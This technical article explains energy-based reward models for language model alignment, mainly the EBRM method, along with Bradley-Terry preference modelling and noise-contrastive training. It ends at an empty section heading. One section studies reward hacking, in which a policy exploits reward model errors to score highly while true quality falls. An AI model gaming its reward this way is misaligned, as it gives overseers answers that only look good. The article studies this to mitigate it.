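# Energy-based reward models as an alternative to scalar rewards for language model alignment

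## Scalar reward models, preference noise and energy functions

An energy-based reward model is a neural network that estimates how plausible each possible score is for a language model's answer, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the answer a single score. Developers train reward models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, then use the scores to train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. A single score doesn't show how uncertain it is, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers that score well without being good. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) proposes EBRM, a small energy-based network that revises an existing reward model's scores, to address both problems. How much this can help depends on what the single score leaves out and on where the errors that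 training exploits come from.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models belong to a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set them out as follows. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning: they take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no one correct answer to write. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so in the next stage annotators compare answers from the model, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. In the last stage, policy optimisation, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that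 its answers earn higher rewards. (The "policy" is the language model itself, regarded as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but does not include how much better the preferred answer was or why.

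To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer, which would predict the next word, with a layer that produces one number. The rest of the network turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a long vector $e(x,y)$, the embedding, and the new layer turns the embedding into a reward $r(x,y)$. What connects these rewards to the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

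$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator rejected. A correct lead of 3 costs about 0.05, and a lead of 3 in the wrong direction costs about 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences count: adding 5 to every reward leaves the loss as it was. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, which is worth remembering when a method places a probability distribution over reward values.

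The Bradley-Terry formula rests on assumptions that its users seldom state. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one sufficient set in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and picks the response with the larger sum. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula gives the share of annotators who would choose $y_1$. But Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the randomness comes from the act of comparison instead of from differences between annotators, so the formula alone cannot distinguish annotators who disagree with each other from annotators who are each inconsistent.

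They also point out that reward models have very few comparisons per response. A public leaderboard where users compare chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or about 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, by contrast, a given response typically appears in a single comparison, so the reward model can only work by generalising across similar embeddings.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves the language model unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses that reach the user. The usual measure of that shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. For best-of-$n$, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for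 $n=1{,}000$.

Policy optimisation changes the language model's weights instead, commonly through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its price. The best policy under this objective has a closed form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains the Bayesian reading of this result, in which the starting model is a prior over responses and the reward is the evidence that updates it. On that reading, overconfident rewards are overstated evidence.

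### What a 60/40 split hides

Suppose 60% of labels favour response A over response B. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward gap, the average loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.6$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, that is, at $\Delta = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. (With one label per pair, a real reward model only gets near this value by pooling similar pairs.)

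Quite different groups of people produce that 0.41. Every rater might be mildly torn and choose A six times in ten. Or 60% of raters might choose A every time while 40% choose B every time. Or 20% might firmly want A while the other 80% have no preference at all and toss a mental coin because the form demands an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, gave a vocabulary for these cases. The aggregate preference $\mu$ runs from $-1$ to 1 and equals 0.2 in all of them. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, from one rater to another, of a rater's average choice. The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the probability of a response that is really neither A nor B. Their formulas give these values for the example:

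| Raters | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mildly torn | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% firmly for A, 40% firmly for B | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly for A, 80% indifferent | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. Any $\tau$ and $\alpha$ with $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$ fit the same labels equally well, and any test for distinguishing two such populations will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a better network helps.

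Different data does help. If the same raters answer the same question again, the gap between the last two columns of the table equals $\tau/2$. If raters may abstain, the abstentions reveal $\alpha$. The argument assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent given that rater's leanings, and raters who remember their earlier answers would look firmer than they are. Some preference datasets already contain several annotations per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns four of these, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, into soft labels, which are fractions such as 0.6 in place of a single winner. Soft labels measure the split on a particular pair much better than one vote can, but by the theorem they don't show whether the raters behind the split are firm or wavering.

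The difference matters because policy optimisation amplifies small gaps in reward. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the closed form above with $\beta = 1$ yields a policy that gives A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. Each person loses little if everyone was mildly torn, but if 40% of people firmly wanted B, they now almost never get it. Drawing on social choice, Rawat argues that pooling labels from people who differ does not recover a neutral human preference, and that the fitted score reflects an aggregation rule that nobody explicitly chose.

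All of this is preference disagreement, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains with unlimited data because people differ or are undecided. A small reward gap can also come from labelling error. If everybody prefers A but one label in ten is an accidental error, the labels split 90/10 and the fitted gap is 2.2, although the true preference is unanimous. These accidental errors pull the gap towards zero, but systematic errors are worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many labellers do this, more data will only make the reward model more confident in the error.

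Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more preference data would remove. It should be largest for responses unlike any in the training set. A scalar reward model has no separate output for this uncertainty, so it scores an unfamiliar response without indicating that the score may be less reliable.

One can at least check whether the predicted probabilities match what people choose. A reward model is calibrated if, among the comparisons to which it assigns a probability of 70%, people choose the favoured response about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the standard summary, the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ and computes

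$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\,\big|.$$

Suppose a model assigns 90% to 60 comparisons out of 100, and people agree with it on 75% of those. It assigns 60% to the other 40, and people agree with it on exactly 60%. Its calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. Because preference datasets list the winner first, RewardUQ adds a flipped copy of every comparison before it computes the error. A model that predicts 50% for every comparison then has zero error, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy. Calibration also cannot distinguish the populations in the table, because a prediction of 60% is perfectly calibrated for each of them.

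### Reward hacking and the proxy-and-gold experiment

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Researchers had often seen it but rarely measured it, because tracking true quality through a training run takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as the winner. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

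The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d),$$

with constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level by $d = a/b$. They had settled on that form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000, which is a better test than most fitted curves get. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the decline came later. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

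In these runs, the KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, but it is still a reason to try to fix the reward itself.

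Gao and colleagues' explanation for why the gold score fell matters for any fix based on uncertainty. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, the gold score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly, so this noise alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to responses leaving the region where the proxy had learned anything reliable. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this holds throughout its training data, and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

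The gold model's labels also contained no disagreement or errors, yet reward hacking still appeared. Hacking therefore does not require noisy preferences, and a method that models disagreement well may do nothing to prevent it unless it also accounts for the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar responses. As its designers acknowledged, the experiment cannot show the harm that arises when the labels themselves miss what people want.

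Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and put the noise back. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training. In theory, and approximately in the experiments, the achievable gain in gold score grew as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. (For the smallest proxy, the data could not clearly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.) This suggests that the safe distance from the starting model grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of them contradicted the gold ranking, but the gain followed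 much the same curve, with a slightly looser fit. Given enough data, a scalar reward model thus seems able to average out random noise in the labels.

### Energy functions

An energy-based model replaces the single output with a function that rates every possible output. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define it through an energy function $E(x)$, which assigns a number to each configuration $x$, low for plausible configurations and high for implausible ones. To turn energies into probabilities, one exponentiates and divides by the total:

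$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x))\,dx.$$

The total $Z$ is the partition function. It makes the probabilities add up to one, and for discrete configurations it is a sum. In a conditional model one variable is given and the energy rates the other. For rewards, the given variable is the embedding $e$ of a prompt and response, and the model rates each candidate reward $r$:

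$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{\exp(f(e,r))}{Z(e)}, \qquad Z(e) = \int \exp(f(e,r))\,dr.$$

The minus sign is gone because Lochab and Zhang use $f = -E$. A high $f$ therefore means that a reward value is plausible, not that the reward is high. For example, a large $f(e,-1)$ means that a reward of $-1$, which indicates a poor response, is very plausible under the model.

Suppose that only three rewards are possible, $-1$, 0 and 1, and take two responses with the following invented values of $f$:

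| Reward $r$ | $f$, response A | $\exp(f)$ | $p(r \mid e)$ | $f$, response B | $\exp(f)$ | $p(r \mid e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | $-1$ | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 3.16 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.57 |
| Partition function $Z(e)$ | | 11.55 | | | 7.14 | |

Both distributions have a mean of about 0.19, so a scalar model that reported the mean would give both responses the same score. Response A is probably middling, while Response B is probably either good or bad, and the reward nearest B's mean is the least plausible of the three. The most plausible reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so a method that reports the peak of the distribution ranks B above A, while a method that penalizes spread ranks A above B.

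Adding the same constant to every $f$ for a response multiplies the exponentials and $Z(e)$ by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Because $Z(e)$ is the same for every reward, finding the peak does not require it, but computing a probability does. With three possible rewards, the partition function $Z(e)$ is a sum of three terms, and with a continuous reward it is an integral along a line. For an energy function on whole responses, it would be a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute directly.

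## The case for an energy function over reward scores

Lochab and Zhang attribute the problems with scalar reward models to noisy preference labels and to scores that don't indicate uncertainty, which together let some poor responses get confident high scores. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a speech explaining, with scientific evidence, why one gender is superior to the other. The base reward model, the already trained scalar model that EBRM revises, gave 7.10 to a polite refusal and 10.59 to a response containing the speech. If a second model could rate how plausible a reward of 10.59 is for that response, a search for a more plausible reward might end much lower. After EBRM's revision, the refusal scored 6.46 and the speech 0.49.

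Researchers already had remedies for overconfident rewards, such as training several reward models and comparing their scores. Lochab and Zhang object that these remedies require several copies of the model or compute-intensive retraining, or correct only one known bias, such as a preference for long answers. They wanted a method that could be added to a single trained reward model without new annotations or changes to its weights.

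### Training data from the base model's own scores

The base model in the main experiments has 44 million parameters. Lochab and Zhang built it from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained it on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions with pairs of responses. For each prompt and response, it produces an embedding $e$ of 512 numbers and a reward $r = \phi^\top e$, a weighted sum of those numbers. EBRM leaves both the embedding and this reward unchanged.

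A network needs examples of rewards to learn which rewards are plausible, but preference data contains none. Lochab and Zhang therefore use the base model's scores as examples. They run the base model on the preference data it was trained on and store each response's embedding and reward. They drop every pair in which the base model gave the rejected response the higher reward, which removes about 25% of the data.

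The paper describes the filter as a way to eliminate contradictory samples. A contradiction can mean that either the label or the base model is wrong. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels and also served as the gold model, so by that standard a dropped pair is a mistake by the base model. Dropping these pairs keeps the new network from imitating bad scores, but it also removes examples that could have taught the network to recognize them. After filtering, the labels have almost no further role, because the training loss contains embeddings and rewards but no term for which response won.

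EBRM's method comes from computer vision. Gustafsson, Danelljan and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Models for Deep Probabilistic Regression*, used an energy function to revise other networks' estimates of a person's age from a photograph. This reduced a standard network's average error from 4.81 years to 4.65, and also improved the estimates of the four other networks they tried it on. But they trained their energy function on the people's recorded ages, which contained information about where the other networks went wrong, whereas EBRM's energy function trains on the outputs of the model it is meant to correct. The age result shows that the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method will find a base reward model's errors.

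The new network is small, with about 1 million parameters, or roughly 3% of the base model's size. Three layers turn a candidate reward $r$ into 64 numbers, and three more combine these with the embedding to produce $f(e,r)$. During training, dropout randomly switches off half of the units in most layers, a common way to keep a network from memorising the data.

### Fitting the network without the partition function

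The textbook way to fit $f$ is maximum likelihood, which minimises

$$-\log p(r \mid e) = \log Z(e) - f(e,r).$$

Gustafsson and colleagues estimated partition functions like $Z(e)$ by importance sampling, which draws values from a known distribution $q$ and averages $\exp(f)/q$ over them. Lochab and Zhang later tried likelihood training with an approximate $Z(e)$ and found it unstable or less effective.

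They used noise-contrastive estimation, which *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) credits to a 2010 paper by Gutmann and Hyvärinen. The method mixes real values with artificial ones from a known noise distribution and trains the network to tell them apart. To do this well, the network has to learn how much more common each value is among the real values than among the artificial ones. Since the density of the artificial values is known, this ratio is enough to recover the density of the real ones without computing $Z(e)$.

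EBRM uses NCE+, a variant of noise-contrastive estimation that Gustafsson, Danelljan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Model for Regression* to handle annotation noise. A person who draws a box around an object in a photograph may place its edges slightly wrong, so NCE+ adds a small random offset to each label instead of treating it as exact. In object detection, this raised average precision from 39.5% with the ordinary method to 39.7%. On synthetic data without annotation noise, it made practically no difference.

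They also compared the method with likelihood training, and the results only partly explain the instability that Lochab and Zhang encountered. With few samples, importance sampling sometimes failed for numerical reasons, while noise-contrastive estimation worked with a single noise value per example. But with 1,024 samples on one-dimensional problems, importance sampling came slightly closer to the true distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.062, compared with 0.068 for noise-contrastive estimation and 0.066 for NCE+. Since a reward is also one-dimensional, one could get a good estimate of $Z(e)$ by evaluating $f$ at a few hundred evenly spaced rewards, so the partition function is not much of an obstacle here.

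The training data is a more likely source of trouble. Because $r = \phi^\top e$, each embedding has exactly one reward, so the likelihood keeps growing as $f$ forms a narrower and narrower spike at that reward. The random offset in NCE+ prevents this by giving the target a fixed width. If this explanation is right, the offset matters more in EBRM than in object detection, where it was a refinement.

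### The loss, worked by hand

For each stored reward $r_i$, training draws two kinds of values. The positive is $r_i^{(0)} = r_i + \nu_i$, where the offset $\nu_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\beta\sigma^2$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The negatives $r_i^{(1)},\dots,r_i^{(M)}$ come from $p_N(r \mid r_i)$, a normal distribution centred on $r_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Lochab and Zhang set $\sigma = 3.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $M = 768$, so the positives have a standard deviation of about 1.11. The loss for a batch of $n$ responses is

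$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp\big(f(e_i,r_i^{(0)}) - \log p_N(r_i^{(0)} \mid r_i)\big)}{\sum_{m=0}^{M}\exp\big(f(e_i,r_i^{(m)}) - \log p_N(r_i^{(m)} \mid r_i)\big)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the positive when classifying which of the $M+1$ values is the positive. Subtracting $\log p_N$ corrects for how the negatives were sampled. Values far from $r_i$ are rarely drawn, so each one counts for more.

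This example uses a response with a base reward of 1, an offset of 0.7 and only two negatives, $-2.5$ and 8. The network's values of $f$ below are invented. The constant part of $\log p_N$ is the same in every row, so it cancels and leaves a correction of $(r-1)^2/(2 \times 3.5^2)$.

| Value | Reward $r$ | $f(e,r)$ | Correction | Sum | $\exp(\text{sum})$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.7 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 7.54 | 0.63 |
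| Negative | $-2.5$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| Negative | 8 | $-1$ | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.23 |

The loss is $-\log 0.63 \approx 0.46$. A network that gave every reward the same $f$ would have a loss of 2.29 on these values. The shares also give the slope of the loss, which is $0.63 - 1 = -0.37$ at the positive and 0.14 and 0.23 at the two negatives. A training step therefore raises $f$ near 1.7 and lowers it near $-2.5$ and, more strongly, near 8. Dai and Du find that all the main ways of fitting an energy function share this contrastive pattern of raising $f$ at the data and lowering it elsewhere.

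A negative can be a plausible reward. With $\sigma = 3.5$, about 22% of the 768 negatives (some 170) fall within 1 unit of the base reward, compared with 63% of the positives. The network learns the shape of the distribution from that difference in frequency.

Adding a constant to $f$ for one response changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The original two-way form of noise-contrastive estimation also estimates the normalising constant, as *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* explains, but EBRM's version does not. The peak height of $f$ therefore can't be used to compare confidence between two responses, and only the shape of the curve is informative.

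According to the same survey, the choice of noise distribution is critical, and noise works best when it is close to the data without matching it. Lochab and Zhang tried values of $\sigma$ from 1.5 to 4. Wider noise helped with ordinary chat, and they judged 3.5 the best compromise across tasks. They compared these values on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that they also used to report EBRM's results, so those results probably overstate the method's performance slightly.

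### What a perfect fit would produce

The loss has a minimum that one can write down. A sufficiently flexible network does best when $\exp(f)/p_N$ is proportional, at every reward, to the density of positives divided by the density of negatives. The negatives' density appears on both sides and drops out, leaving

$$f^*(e,r) = -\frac{(r - \phi^\top e)^2}{2\beta\sigma^2} + c(e).$$

This is a normal distribution centred on the base reward, with a variance of $0.1 \times 3.5^2 \approx 1.23$ for every response. A perfectly trained EBRM would therefore return the base model's scores uncorrected, with the same uncertainty for each.

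Any improvement must therefore come from the ways in which the trained network falls short of this ideal. There are several. The network is small, it trains for only five passes over the data, and heavy dropout stops it from following $\phi^\top e$ exactly. It also has to handle embeddings that it has never met, and there it will tend to treat a response like its neighbours in the training data. Lochab and Zhang give an account of this kind themselves: where similar embeddings come with diverse rewards, the network forms a broad distribution, and where the rewards agree it forms a narrow one. (They measured broader distributions for ordinary chat than for safety or reasoning questions.)

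On this reading, EBRM is a form of smoothing. The base reward is linear in the embedding, so averaging over neighbours changes little in the middle of the data. It should have the most effect at the edges, where most of the neighbours lie to one side and where responses with suspiciously high rewards are often found. An error that runs through the whole training set should remain. If the base model overrates length everywhere, it also overrates the neighbours of a long response, so the revised score will still be too high. Lochab and Zhang are more hopeful and argue that EBRM captures subtle misalignments beyond the biases that people have already identified. Nothing in the loss ensures this, so the claim has to be supported by experiments.

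It is unclear whether the network was trained on rejected responses, and this could matter a great deal. The dataset contains both preferred and rejected responses, but the printed training algorithm draws batches of preferred responses only. The loss refers to $r_i$, which fits either procedure. If the network was trained on preferred responses alone, its output for a typical rejected response is an extrapolation from better ones, and the labels influence training a second time by determining which responses are used.

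Lochab and Zhang give eight examples in which the base model had overrated the rejected response. EBRM lowered the scores of the preferred responses by 0.84 on average and those of the rejected ones by 6.6. One would expect this pattern if the network follows the base reward closely only on the kind of response people prefer, but also if the examples were picked to illustrate inflated scores, so the pattern doesn't establish that the network behaves this way. Anyone replicating the method should follow the released code on this point, because the two procedures could produce quite different models.

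### Searching for the most plausible reward

For each new response, the base model computes an embedding and a reward $r_0$. EBRM then searches for the reward with the highest $f$. *Learning Proposals for Practical Energy-Based Regression* (2021) describes the usual procedure for such methods, which is to start from an initial estimate and adjust it to increase $f$. EBRM starts from $r_0$ if it lies between $-2$ and 2, and otherwise from a random value in that range.

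Each step moves the candidate reward uphill:

$$r \leftarrow r + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(e,r)}{\partial r},$$

with a step size $\lambda$ of 0.5 at first. If the new $f$ is the highest so far, the algorithm stores the new $r$ as $r^*$. If not, it cuts $\lambda$ to a tenth. After at most 50 steps it returns $r^*$.

Suppose $f$ has the ideal shape above, the base reward is 1 and the search starts at 0. The slope is $(1-r)/1.225$, so the first step reaches 0.41, the second 0.65 and the third 0.79, and after ten steps the candidate is within 0.01 of the peak. In the version by Gustafsson and colleagues, the candidate moves only when $f$ improves, whereas EBRM's printed algorithm always moves and records the best point. The difference is probably slight, because two failed steps shrink $\lambda$ to 0.005, which nearly stops the search.

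The starting point can matter more. Climbing finds the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. If a response is probably either good or bad, with one peak near $-1$ and another near 1, the starting point determines which peak becomes its reward. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore ran the climb from several starting points at once, which adds little time on a graphics processor, while EBRM uses only one.

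Lochab and Zhang chose the range from $-2$ to 2 because most of the base model's rewards lie inside it. On the training data, the rewards have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If they are roughly normal, only about 60% fall in the range, so about 40% of searches start from a random value. The best of 16 responses drawn from such a distribution has an expected reward of about 4.7, so searches for the leading candidates in best-of-$n$ selection would usually start from a random value. All sixteen base rewards in the eight printed examples are above 2.

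The random start is sensible because an inflated score should not anchor the search that is meant to correct it. The starting point makes no difference when $f$ has one clear peak, but when $f$ is flat or has several peaks, the same response can receive different rewards on different runs. This extra noise falls mainly on the high-scoring responses that selection and training depend on. Evaluating $f$ on a grid would remove the randomness and find the highest peak every time. It would also give the mean and variance of the distribution. EBRM returns only the peak, so the training algorithm gets no information about the distribution's width.

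The range is also specific to one base model. Because the zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards is arbitrary, a limit of 2 doesn't carry over from one reward model to another. When Lochab and Zhang applied EBRM to Skywork, a much stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters, they first rescaled its rewards to lie between $-4$ and 4. They started every search from a random value between $-1$ and 1, regardless of the base reward, and changed both $\lambda$ and its rate of decay. They also used different settings for the two benchmarks, including the number of training passes. EBRM therefore needs tuning for each new base model, although Lochab and Zhang call it a "plug-and-play" enhancement and the base model itself needs no retraining.

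### Inside an existing pipeline

EBRM can be used wherever a pipeline uses a reward score. In best-of-$n$ selection, the base model scores the $n$ responses, EBRM revises each score, and the user receives the response with the highest $r^*$. Only the order of the scores matters, so if EBRM lowered every score without changing their order, the user would receive the same response.

In PPO, $r^*$ replaces $r$ in the objective, and the KL penalty and its weight $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ stay the same. PPO doesn't need the reward's derivative, so the search inside EBRM causes no difficulty. Lochab and Zhang report that policies trained this way start reward hacking later. But the size of the rewards matters in PPO. If EBRM halved every gap between rewards, the best policy would be the same as with the base reward and $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ doubled. A revision that mostly pulls in extreme scores will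 have some of this effect, unless the training code rescales rewards. Some of the delay in hacking could then come from the policy moving more slowly, and a comparison at equal values of $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ can't rule this out.

The cost is moderate. Training the energy network took about 465 seconds. Lochab and Zhang also timed three methods on the RewardBench test set:

| Method | Parameters | Scoring time |
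|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 44 million | 21.9 seconds |
| EBRM | 45 million | 42.5 seconds |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 132 million | 64.6 seconds |

EBRM adds 2% to the parameters and 94% to the scoring time. It computes the embedding only once, but the search then runs the small network forwards and backwards up to 50 times in sequence. An ensemble's members can run in parallel on separate processors, so with enough hardware the ensemble could be faster. EBRM's clearer advantages are that it uses less memory and doesn't require training three reward models. In PPO, the language model also has to write every response before the reward model can score it, so the extra scoring time is probably a small part of the total.

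### The claim to generalise Bradley-Terry and Thurstone

Lochab and Zhang also make a theoretical argument for EBRM, which is that it generalises two classical models of choice. One is the Bradley-Terry model. The other dates from 1927 and is due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who treated the value of each option as a random draw from a normal distribution. With means $u_1$ and $u_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first response wins with probability

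$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A lead of 1 gives a 76% chance of winning if both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% if both are 3. Uncertainty about a response thus has a direct effect on the predicted choice, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model only the difference in reward counts.

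EBRM assumes no particular shape for the distribution of rewards, so it generalises the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models in the range of distributions it can represent. Setting $f = -(r-u)^2/2s^2$ gives Thurstone's normal distribution. Setting $f = -(r-u) - \exp(-(r-u))$ gives the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution that the Bradley-Terry formula requires. A flexible $f$ can also represent distributions with two peaks, which neither model allows.

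The case for an energy function is weaker as a claim about learning from preferences. The two classical models give a probability for each choice, and researchers can fit them directly to people's choices. Lochab and Zhang acknowledge that EBRM has no closed-form expression for the probability that one response beats another. They suggest that approximations might allow EBRM to be trained from scratch by maximum likelihood, but leave that to future work. For now, EBRM trains on rewards from a base model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, so its targets still reflect the Bradley-Terry assumptions.

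Even without a formula, a computer can quickly approximate the preference probability on a grid if we assume that the two rewards are independent, because the probability is then a sum over pairs of possible rewards. In the earlier example with three possible rewards, Response A was probably middling and Response B was probably either good or bad. B has the higher reward 42% of the time, A has it 36% of the time, and they tie the remaining 22%. If ties are split evenly, B wins 53% of comparisons, which is almost a toss-up.

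EBRM, however, returns the peaks, which are 0 for A and 1 for B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means people should prefer B 73% of the time. EBRM's training does not tie the gaps between peaks to how often people prefer one response to another, but PPO's updates depend on those gaps. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.1$, the best policy would give B about 22,000 times as often as A, although the distributions barely favour B.

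## The case for an energy function over responses

EBRM assigns an energy to each possible reward for a response. Other researchers define the energy over responses, so every text a language model could write for a given prompt has an energy. The resulting distribution over responses has a partition function that sums over all possible texts. Ordinary RLHF already contains such a distribution, although its users seldom describe it that way.

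### The best policy as an energy-based model

In the objective of policy optimisation, the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

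The values in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

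A distribution of this form is a base distribution multiplied by the exponential of minus an energy, which Dai and Du call a residual energy-based model. Here the base is the starting model and the energy is $-r/\beta$. Every scalar reward model in a pipeline with a KL penalty therefore already supplies an energy function over responses, and is both scalar and energy-based in this sense. Lochab and Zhang's proposal differs in which variable the distribution covers.

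### How DPO cancels the partition function

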